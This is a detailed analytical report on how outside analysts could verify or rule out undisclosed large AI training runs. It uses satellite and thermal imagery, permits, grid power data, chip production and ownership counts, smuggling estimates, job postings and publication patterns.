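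Thermal images may narrow such gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips inside run constantly. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched a satellite that takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu's promotional article *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises that customers will see a facility start up days or weeks before its owner announces it, whatever the weather. However, thick cloud blocks thermal infrared as well as visible light. Heat also doesn't show whether a facility is used for AI. According to Payload, a space-industry publication, the image SatVu used to promote this use of its earlier satellite showed a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas.

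### When images contradict the owner

Owners' statements about their sites are often wrong, as the Federation of American Scientists found when it compared announcements about two data centers with images of them.

The developer Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. An image from the day before confirmed this. On 21 April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but the builders had not finished laying the foundations on 3 April, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna had first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, and later moved the completion of an initial phase to December 2026.

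SpaceXAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, its older data center in Memphis. Photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 turbines there. The company began to remove the extra ones after public complaints, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12.

Colossus is a more useful precedent than Khazna for testing a developer's denial. Khazna exaggerated its progress, so an analyst who believed it would have suspected a site that could not yet train anything. The Colossus site in Memphis had more equipment than its paperwork showed, and that discrepancy matters when a developer may have more computing capacity than it admits. But community groups already knew where Colossus was when they hired a plane to look at it, so they did not have to find an unknown site.

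Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing industry, argued in late 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they show little about the number of chips, their type or how much electricity they use. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still independently confirm construction and give a broad estimate of capacity. Later work on cooling equipment has resolved part of the objection by estimating power to within a factor of 1.4, which is accurate enough for many purposes. Information about the type of chip still comes mostly from sales data.

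But the reply concerns sites that somebody has already located, and a claim that no training run took place also depends on sites that nobody has found. On finding those sites, the Federation largely agrees with the skeptics. It considers satellite images poorly suited to identifying data centers from scratch, because even very large ones can look too generic. Outsiders have found other hidden construction this way. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes how commercial images exposed Chinese missile silos. But missile silos are easier to recognize than data centers, which look much like warehouses until the cooling units are installed.

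### Gaps in the images

The satellite company Planet claims to photograph all the land on Earth every day, according to Good Authority. These images are too coarse for counting most fans, and clouds spoil many of them. Sharp images cost between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so covering 10,000 square kilometers once, an area the size of Lebanon, would cost at least about $150,000. Open-source analysts therefore rely mostly on archived images, which may not include any from the weeks in question. Satellite companies can also delay or withhold images, and the US government can order the companies it licenses to do so. An analyst should count a place without usable images as unsearched.

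Faked images are a newer concern. In July 2026 Google paused its AI satellite images after journalists, human rights advocates and open-source analysts objected that people could use them for disinformation (Brumfiel, 2026, *Google pauses AI satellite images, after fears of deepfakes in the sky*). To support a false denial, a forger would need to show an empty field where a data center stands. Analysts can make this deception much harder by buying images of the same place from two companies and comparing both with the free Sentinel-2 archive.

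Some data centers are hard to recognize even in a perfect image. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover it. Amazon is not using the design to hide anything, and Epoch AI expects it to become less practical as chips grow hotter. For now, though, an analyst cannot rule out AI chips in a large building just because it has no visible cooling units.

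### What permits and electricity records add

In the United States a data center normally needs an air quality permit because its backup generators burn diesel, and many local governments publish the applications. These list the number and power of the planned generators, and sometimes include the site's address, owner and blueprints. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak power, but at the largest AI data centers it is more and more often much lower, so Epoch AI checks it against other evidence. Gas turbines need air permits too.

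Requests for electricity also leave traces. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported large new loads in 2024, many of them from data centers. Memphis's utility published the locations and capacities of two substations at Colossus, one of 8 megawatts and one of 150. The Federation of American Scientists inferred from a satellite image that a third substation, similar in size to the larger one, would supply about another 150 megawatts, and the utility's later announcement was consistent with this estimate.

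Permits and power records are good for finding sites early, sometimes before construction starts. They are less useful for determining what an owner eventually builds, and many countries don't publish them. Finding no permit is therefore useful evidence only where a developer would have needed one and the authorities would have put it online.

Utilities have much better data. Most businesses use more electricity by day than by night, but a training cluster runs around the clock. In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) measured how steady a building's use is by its load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A business typically has a load factor of about 0.5. Among 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. In a model of the whole American building stock, hardly any did. The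 796 buildings were not a representative sample. If their rate held for the 492,000 buildings in the model that use this much power, there would be about 3,700 to check. At the model's own rate, there would be about eight. A government with inspectors could manage either number.

Utilities have already found loads this small. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at some 4,000 sites by Parshall's estimate. Each site used roughly as much electricity as 16 H100s with their servers and cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and looked for illegal users where the two did not match. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

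Koopmanschap and Barten are more pessimistic about small loads. They argue that a facility with 100 H100e, drawing about 100 kilowatts, would blend in with millions of American businesses that have refrigeration or run day and night. Parshall's figures suggest that this is too pessimistic, because only about 943,000 US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and few of those have a flat load. Outsiders cannot get meter readings, so the disagreement matters little to them. A government could get readings for its own country and might publish its findings, but the readings would not directly reveal a cluster that shared a meter with a much larger consumer or generated its own power.

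There are fewer candidates at large sizes, but a higher share of them run around the clock, including smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts and up to 500 megawatts at a single site. A flat load of 50 megawatts is therefore a reason to look at a site, but isn't enough to identify it. Finer measurements by a utility, at the site's meter or further up the grid, may also separate training from inference.

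Analysts can use existing lists to rule out many of the look-alikes. The *451 Research Data Center Knowledge Base* covers more than 13,000 data centers in 130 countries, including cryptocurrency sites, according to Princeton University. An analyst who finds a suspicious building can look it up there before buying new images.

National electricity statistics are too coarse to reveal secret data centers. Wasil and colleagues suggested looking for them in electricity data, much as economists have compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were too high. But a run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days needs 12 to 31 megawatts of IT power, less than a hundredth of a percent of average American demand.

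### Why coverage is not detection probability

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. In November 2025 the figure was 15%, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A small group using public information had roughly tripled its estimated coverage in 13 months, during a building boom.

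The 46% is a share of computing capacity, much of which is in a few enormous sites, so it isn't the chance that the search would have found a given site. Suppose the world had 100 large data centers with 100,000 H100e each and 1,000 small ones with 5,000 each. A database with 65 of the large ones and 80 of the small ones would cover 46% of the capacity. It would contain 65% of the large sites but only 8% of the small ones, and the 8% is the relevant figure for a run that fits in a small site.

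The real database has a similar bias, partly by design. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also warns that many data centers below 100 megawatts may be missing, and that together they could hold a lot of computing capacity. A developer who spread a run of 10^27 FLOP over a year would need only 34 to 84 megawatts of IT power.

Epoch AI's database is much better evidence about a run in Texas than about one in Sichuan. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a website that maps Epoch AI's data, counted three Chinese sites among 86 and attributed the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify. None of the five largest sites that Epoch AI lists by IT power is in China. Open sources still provide some evidence about Chinese sites. For Horinger, the analysts had a local government's notice about one building and a published figure for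 how many of the area's server racks were occupied.

Coverage can also understate what a search could find, because the analysts have not yet looked at much of the 54% of the world's capacity that is missing from their data. If an analyst concentrates on one company in one region for several months, the chance of finding a site there could be well above 46%, though it could be far below that if the owner is trying to hide the site.

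Coverage helps show how much computing capacity is missing from the database. The 96 sites have 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, or roughly 12 to 18 million H100e at the efficiency of New Carlisle and Colossus 2. If that is 46% of the world's capacity, another 14 to 21 million H100e are outside the database. Even if it is 79%, the remainder is 3 to 5 million, enough for more than 20 simultaneous 100-day runs of 10^27 FLOP. Most of this capacity surely belongs to well-known companies doing ordinary work, but the database alone cannot rule out a 10^27 FLOP run.

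A more direct way to estimate detection probability is to check whether the search had already found sites that came to light in some other way. It had not found Amazon's campus in Mississippi, which the analysts learned of from a newspaper. Outsiders would learn more from a long list of such checks than from the coverage figure.

### A test without misses, and what it proves

The best-known test of satellite detection comes from Joshua Clymer, who wrote a program in 2025 that classifies sites as data centers or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

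The program's perfect score on facilities above 10 megawatts means little without the number of sites tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not give. If the program misses a share p of large data centers, the chance that it recognizes n of them in a row is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After n successes and no misses, the true miss rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

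| Large data centers recognized, none missed | True miss rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% (26% by the exact formula) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Likewise, a program that missed small data centers only 47% of the time would still have a 5% chance of missing all four in the test. The test therefore shows that the program is bad at recognizing small sites, but not that it is useless.

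Even with a large sample, Clymer could only have tested the program on sites that people had already identified as data centers, and those are presumably easier to recognize than the ones nobody has found. The program would also have to reject buildings that aren't data centers. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings, so wrongly flagging 1% of them would produce 59,000 false alarms. By comparison, Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The Federation of American Scientists describes automated searches for data centers as still mostly conceptual.

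The literature relies heavily on this one test. Parshall writes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, citing Koopmanschap and Barten. They in turn rely on Clymer and acknowledge that their figure rests on a single analysis. Several papers that give the 10-megawatt figure may therefore be relying on the same evidence.

### How small a facility can be before the search fails

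Data centers are also likely to become hard to find at around 10 megawatts for physical reasons. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would be visible at facilities of four sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per H100e. The table adds the largest training run each facility could complete in 100 days at 40% utilization.

| Facility (H100e) | Power | Largest run in 100 days (FLOP) | Cooling visible from above | If nobody hides it | If the owner hides it |
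|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 × 10^26 | Very large plant | Mostly detectable | Hard to hide, but not excluded |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 7 × 10^25 | Cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly detectable | Not excluded |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 7 × 10^24 | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much harder to detect | Not excluded |
| 100 | 100 kW | 7 × 10^23 | Ordinary air conditioners | No distinctive sign | Not excluded |

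A facility with 10,000 H100e fits into about 2,000 square meters but needs as much cooling as a far larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is suspicious. A facility with 1,000 H100e has no cooling towers. One with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter shipping container and uses a kind of air conditioner found on 43% of commercial buildings.

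At California's and New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a 100-day run needs a site just large enough that a search is likely to find it, while a year-long run can use a site below that size. At the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the site can be below that size for either duration. Only runs of around 10^27 FLOP or more would need a single site well above it even if they took a year, and dividing such a run among several sites could bring each one below it.

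Concealment weakens some kinds of evidence more than others. An underground or underwater site would be less visible in satellite images, and one with its own generators would not appear in a utility's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) treats open sources and satellite images mainly as ways to pick out suspicious sites for inspectors to visit, and warns that well-hidden sites would be hard to find with either. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully exclude a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. To set an upper limit on its size, they ask how many of the chips ever made have no known owner.

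## Counting chips to limit what could have been trained

The strongest argument that a training run did not take place is that the developer lacked the chips for it. A search of satellite images misses some places, but a limit on a developer's total chips covers every site, including those satellites cannot see into. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days takes about 146,000 H100e. If an analyst could show that a company never had access to more than 50,000, that would rule out the run even if some buildings had not been searched.

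An analyst can rule out a run this way only if the error in the chip count is smaller than the number of chips the run needed. Chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, so even a small percentage error can hide a large cluster.

### The few companies that can make them

An AI chip's logic die does the arithmetic, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it supply the data. A packaging plant mounts both on a shared base with thousands of very fine connections.

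Very few companies can carry out any step of making frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic dies and dominates advanced packaging, while SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today and will remain so for some years. China is a partial exception because it has its own logic and memory makers, but their output is small and their technology is older.

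Anyone with a large stock of frontier chips must therefore have got them, directly or through middlemen, from a handful of factories. Analysts can also estimate chip production from parts, since no company can ship more chips than its supplies of logic, packaging and memory allow. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a database meant to show which of these parts limits production. Counts based on parts can be wrong. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips that year, but the later estimate is about 2 million.

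### From revenue to a number of chips

That later estimate comes from *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), which explains how Epoch AI counts chips whose makers rarely publish how many they sell. Nvidia, the largest seller, reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, using the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price to estimate how many chips were sold.

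Estimating the number of chips sold from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price. Late in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company had sold 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. The analysts' own figure for Hopper revenue was about $126 billion, which would mean about 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

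Huang's statement also allowed a rare check on the whole method. The analysts' model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, which was slightly too many, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, where Huang's figure was 3 million. The Blackwell estimate was therefore about 15% too low, a respectable error for work done from outside the company. Because a Blackwell is worth about 2.5 H100e, the missing Blackwells amount to about 1.15 million H100e, and the surplus Hoppers offset only about 300,000 of that.

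Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so there are no public sales to count. Google buys its chips, called TPUs, through Broadcom. To estimate how many it has bought, the analysts divide Google's estimated share of Broadcom's AI revenue by a price per chip, which they calculate from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. In January 2026 they changed their assumptions about the margin and about how quickly Google had moved to newer models. This raised their estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but their estimate of total computing capacity by 36%. For Amazon, the analysts started from two data centers with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips and judged that these were roughly half of all Trainium2 chips.

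Most of the 90% ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

### Subtracting the chips with known owners

With a total in hand, the analyst can subtract:

unaccounted-for chips = chips produced − chips retired − chips traced to owners

Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips and subtract 15.7 million that Epoch AI had traced to the companies that own them. Of the 4.5 million left, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some known smaller companies and some unknown.

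They call these figures chips, but the unit must be H100e. China bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s alone, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, so 1.12 million cannot be the number of chips in the country. Nvidia weakened the H20 to comply with American export controls, and all 1.5 million equal only about 224,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimates do fit. They put China's official purchases from Nvidia since 2022 at 400,000 H100e and Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 at 710,000 H100e, for a total of 1.11 million. The unit matters when converting the remainder into training runs, because a million H20s could do less than a sixth of the work of a million H100s.

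Koopmanschap and Barten do not subtract retired chips, and neither does Epoch AI. Subtracting every chip from before 2024 would lower the total by less than a tenth. The world's stock tripled in 2025, and buyers added 2.7 times as much capacity that year as in 2024, so only about 1.7 million H100e can date from before 2024. In any case, an analyst testing a negative claim should subtract only chips known to have been destroyed, because a retired chip can be sold to another company.

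Other omissions make the total too low. Epoch AI counts chips from five designers and leaves out smaller designers, including several in China. Its figures start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other three. They also exclude Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

The chips are "traced" only through estimates, since nobody has followed individual chips to their buyers. Epoch AI takes Nvidia's statements that its largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue, splits that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against what each company spent on equipment. It estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, had 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Adding about 550,000 H100e for SpaceXAI, then called xAI, and 850,000 for CoreWeave,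 which rents out AI chips, gives almost exactly the 15.7 million.

Epoch AI can name the owners of a few more of the 3.36 million outside China. Tesla has said it had 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. Dozens of smaller companies that rent out chips probably own most of the rest, and some of these companies carry out projects promoted by governments outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for. This figure is their judgment, since nobody has yet done the tracing.

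All these figures are also a year old. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chip makers sell each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, they will have sold roughly 50 million H100e in total by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter. If the share without a named owner has stayed at 22%, it now comes to about 11 million H100e.

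### What a million unaccounted-for chips could do

In 100 days, one million H100e could carry out about 68 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP, or a single run of about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for SpaceXAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. An analyst who has accounted for 95% of the world's chips is therefore still far from ruling out a run above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's law.

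Nobody could be sure, either, whether the remainder was one million, two million or none, because a 5% error in a total of 20 million is a million. The disagreement with Huang over Blackwells was slightly larger than that.

However, an error changes the remainder only if it affects the total and the traced chips by different amounts. The January revision of the TPU figures added about a million H100e, given that Google had almost 4 million H100e of TPUs at the end of 2025. It left the remainder unchanged because Epoch AI assigns every TPU to Google, so the total and the traced chips rose by the same amount. Errors about Nvidia's customers do change the remainder. Analysts' estimates gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, while an estimate from Microsoft's own spending gave about 18%. The difference is a few hundred thousand H100e, which belong either to Microsoft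 or to another owner and are enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days.

A remainder like this is a gap in the records and doesn't show that a hidden cluster exists. Iraq could not account for some of its weapons material, but that material turned out not to be a hidden arsenal. Some of the chips were not running yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that only 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, because installation takes one or two quarters.

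### Owning chips and using them

Even a perfect list of chip owners would not show who was using the chips, which is what matters most for many claims. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's most capable AI developers, own very few of the chips they use, so a count by owner would greatly understate what they could train.

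Analysts need different evidence to estimate how many chips a company uses. OpenAI disclosed that the data centers it rents had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converted to about 1.7 million H100e. Its reported $16 billion of spending on cloud computing that year implies a similar figure. Anthropic probably had at least a million H100e. The estimate for Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is much less certain. Google owned about 5 million H100e, but it says that roughly half of its computing for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and an unknown part of the rest goes to tasks such as choosing advertisements. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts DeepMind's total between 1 and 2.5 million.

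The five developers with the most computing capacity together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to less prominent developers, companies that run freely available models for their customers, and systems that recommend posts and videos. By outside estimates, Meta used about as much of its capacity for recommendation systems as for frontier AI work in mid-2025.

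All this computing outside the leading laboratories weakens two kinds of negative claim. To check a claim that nobody anywhere carried out a certain run, the analyst has to consider thousands of possible users. If the claim is about one company, the analyst has to estimate how much more computing it could have rented, which can change within weeks. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data center in Memphis, with about 300,000 H100e. Those chips alone could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in 49 days, and throughout the run they would appear under SpaceXAI's name in a list of chip owners.

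The 15.7 million traced H100e could therefore have hosted an undisclosed run just as well as the 4.5 million untraced H100e. Tracing them only makes it unlikely that an unknown owner has them in an unknown building.

### Chips that reached China unofficially

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, excluding smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That share is small enough that estimating an upper limit on the size of Chinese training runs seems feasible, but the estimate depends heavily on how many chips are missing from the figure.

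Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses two methods to estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Outside China, the analysts added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. About half of these belong to one case, in which American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, although in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. In the next largest case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could find about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 would equal some 111,000 H100e. If they went to China, and all to one developer, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP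 in 13 days. The analysts reduced the total to allow for false allegations and then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. They assumed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, a guess they based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The result was 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

To estimate sales inside China, where selling these chips is legal, the analysts multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, and the analysts assumed there were 38 to 150 in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. They then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. The result was 700,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

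The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging. But the analysts averaged them, which by their own account narrows the range, so anyone who needs an upper limit has reason to keep the 2.3 million in mind. Agreement with earlier work adds limited support because the estimates are not independent. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, later put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI took much of its dealer method from CNAS, so all three would be wrong if CNAS misjudged the market.

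Customs records provide a more independent comparison. Epoch AI uses them, along with Chinese production, to estimate that about 10% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China. Official purchases, Huawei's output and the central estimate for smuggling add up to about 9% of the total at the end of 2025.

### Huawei's output and its stockpile of parts

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Estimates of its production in 2025 range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. You et al. suspect that the government's figure covers only chips made entirely from Chinese parts. They favor SemiAnalysis's figure because its work is far more detailed, and estimate that Huawei's output that year was equivalent to 450,000 to 620,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

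Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). Nvidia should ship about 23 million H100e that year, so Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range.

Memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, but a limit calculated from current memory production can be too low if it ignores stockpiles. Before American export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies had bought more than 10 million stacks from abroad, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower, ordinary memory, and the remaining 510,000 depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. An analyst who looked only at China's own HBM production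 would conclude that Huawei could make a small fraction of the chips it can actually make.

The same reasoning gives a tighter limit from 2027, because Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out during 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei could produce around a million H100e a year by 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much HBM as China produces would raise that to 11 million, but the memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

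Huawei chips may also be less effective for training than their H100e ratings suggest. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips. This is useful evidence about 2025, but an analyst setting an upper limit should not rely on it for long, because Huawei and its customers are working to fix the software.

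China also has older chips from before the first controls in 2022. Chinese customers probably bought 10% to 20% of the A100s, the model before the H100, that Nvidia sold before then. Nvidia then sold them two slightly weakened models until the United States banned those too in October 2023. The 400,000 H100e of official purchases include the sales since 2022, but Epoch AI has no figures for earlier years. The chips from those years are slow by current standards and probably add little to the total.

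### Capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries. This was legal under US export controls in early 2026, with some restrictions on customers and uses. Epoch AI mentions ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as a customer of Oracle. Epoch AI's ownership data include the rented chips among the 15.7 million traced ones, but list them under an American owner and don't measure how much capacity Chinese companies rent.

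A count of the chips inside China can put an upper limit on what anyone could have trained there, but not on what Chinese companies could have trained on chips rented in countries such as Malaysia.

### Where the limit holds

Counting chips is a poor way to rule out runs of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP by large companies, but it works for much larger runs and for actors with few chips. The table shows the most computation that each group of chips could have done in 100 days if its owners had used every chip for a single training run. Nobody trains that way, so the figures are upper limits. The last column uses a cautious assumption of 60% utilization.

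| Chips | H100e | Largest run at 40% utilization (FLOP) | Largest run at 60% (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, September 2025 | 120,000 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| SpaceXAI, end of 2025, high estimate | 700,000 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 7.2 × 10^27 |
| Unaccounted for, by Koopmanschap and Barten's judgment | about 1 million | 6.8 × 10^27 | 1.0 × 10^28 |
| China, official purchases and own production | 1.12 million | 7.7 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
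| China, including 1.6 million smuggled H100e | 2.7 million | 1.9 × 10^28 | 2.8 × 10^28 |
| No named owner, outside China's official total | 3.36 million | 2.3 × 10^28 | 3.4 × 10^28 |
| In operation worldwide, end of 2025, high estimate | 16 million | 1.1 × 10^29 | 1.6 × 10^29 |

An analyst can rule out that any developer carried out a training run of 10^29 FLOP in the last 100 days of 2025. The run would have taken most of the AI chips then running in the world, and the customers of every large cloud company would have noticed. Chips without a named owner could have supplied only about a third of the compute for a secret run of that size, so the conclusion would hold even if the chip count were considerably off.

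Whether chip counts can rule out a 10^28 FLOP run depends on the actor. SpaceXAI could not have done such a run in 100 days on its own chips, even at 60% utilization. It would have had to rent about 275,000 more H100e, nearly as many as Colossus 1 has. By the official total, China as a whole had enough chips only if every company gave up its chips for the run and kept utilization high. By the upper estimate for smuggling, it had more than enough. No single Chinese company is likely to have had more than a fraction of either total, but Epoch AI doesn't divide the Chinese figure among companies, so the analyst would need other evidence to estimate that fraction.

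All these limits are 3.65 times as high for a run that lasts a year instead of 100 days. The stock of chips also keeps growing, so a limit calculated for the end of 2025 does not apply at the end of 2026. By then, China alone will have added Huawei's 880,000 H100e and whatever it bought or smuggled.

The argument is strongest for a small organization. A research institute with 2,000 H100e would need two years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the remaining doubt is whether it rented more. Renting enough for the whole run would cost about $70 million at $2 an hour per H100e, which should leave some trace in the institute's accounts.

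## Reading job postings, publications and financial filings

Counting a company's chips can show the most training it could have done, but this is little help with large companies that have capacity to spare. Job advertisements, research papers and accounts might show what such a company actually did, because a company that trains a large model has to employ people and pay bills, and both leave documents behind.

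### Job postings and staff moves

A developer building its first large cluster needs people who can keep thousands of chips working together. It usually advertises for them some months before training starts, so job postings can be one of the earliest traces of a run.

Economists already use job postings to measure AI work inside companies. In *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (2024), Babina, Fedyk and colleagues started from a few core skills, such as machine learning and computer vision. They measured how often every other skill appeared alongside these in postings, and used the results to score jobs. They also scored the résumés of existing employees, because a posting shows only that a company wanted to hire someone. This method is useful for measuring how much a company invests in AI over a year or more, but it has no known miss rate for a single project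 because it wasn't designed to find one.

Résumés have exposed secret government work. In June 2013, shortly after Edward Snowden's leaks, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian found LinkedIn profiles whose owners listed the code names of secret American surveillance programs among their skills. Soghoian knew what to search for because journalists had just published some of the names, but an analyst looking for an unknown training run has no code name to search for.

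Job postings are least informative about the companies most able to train a frontier model. The people who trained a lab's last model can start the next one without new hires, and a growing lab advertises for training engineers year-round. The link between hiring and training runs may weaken further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI. If that works, a lab will need fewer new researchers for each new model.

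Companies also post jobs for work that never happens. Some want to build a list of candidates or look as if they are growing, and others change their plans after posting. The recruiting-software company Greenhouse classed about a fifth of the jobs posted through it in 2024 as "ghost jobs", which nobody was hired to fill. A posting for a pretraining engineer is therefore weak evidence of a run, and the lack of such a posting is hardly evidence against a run at an established lab.

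Hiring is more informative about a newcomer than about an established developer, because a company that has never trained a large model would probably have to recruit a team from companies that have. Former colleagues and reporters tend to notice when ten people leave the same group. However, a newcomer could avoid advertising by recruiting through personal contacts or a contractor, and a state can assign people to the work.

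### When physicists stopped publishing

A lack of documents can be a sign of activity. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see whether anyone had responded to his and Konstantin Petrzhak's 1940 discovery that uranium can split spontaneously. He found no response, and noticed that American physicists who had published on fission before the war had stopped doing so. He concluded that their work had become secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet atomic program.

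Flerov was right about the secrecy, but American physicists had begun holding back papers on fission in 1940, when the government had put only a few thousand dollars into the subject. Because this was well before the large program, he could not have inferred from the missing papers when that program started or how big it was. War work on radar had also taken many physicists away from their usual research, which would have reduced publication even without an atomic program. His letter was not the only warning Stalin's government had, since Soviet spies had reported in autumn 1941 that Britain was working on a bomb.

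The inference depended on how unusual the silence was. Suppose a secret program would have a 90% chance of silencing the field, and the field would have a 5% chance of going silent without one. Silence would then be 18 times as likely with a program as without one, so it should greatly raise suspicion.

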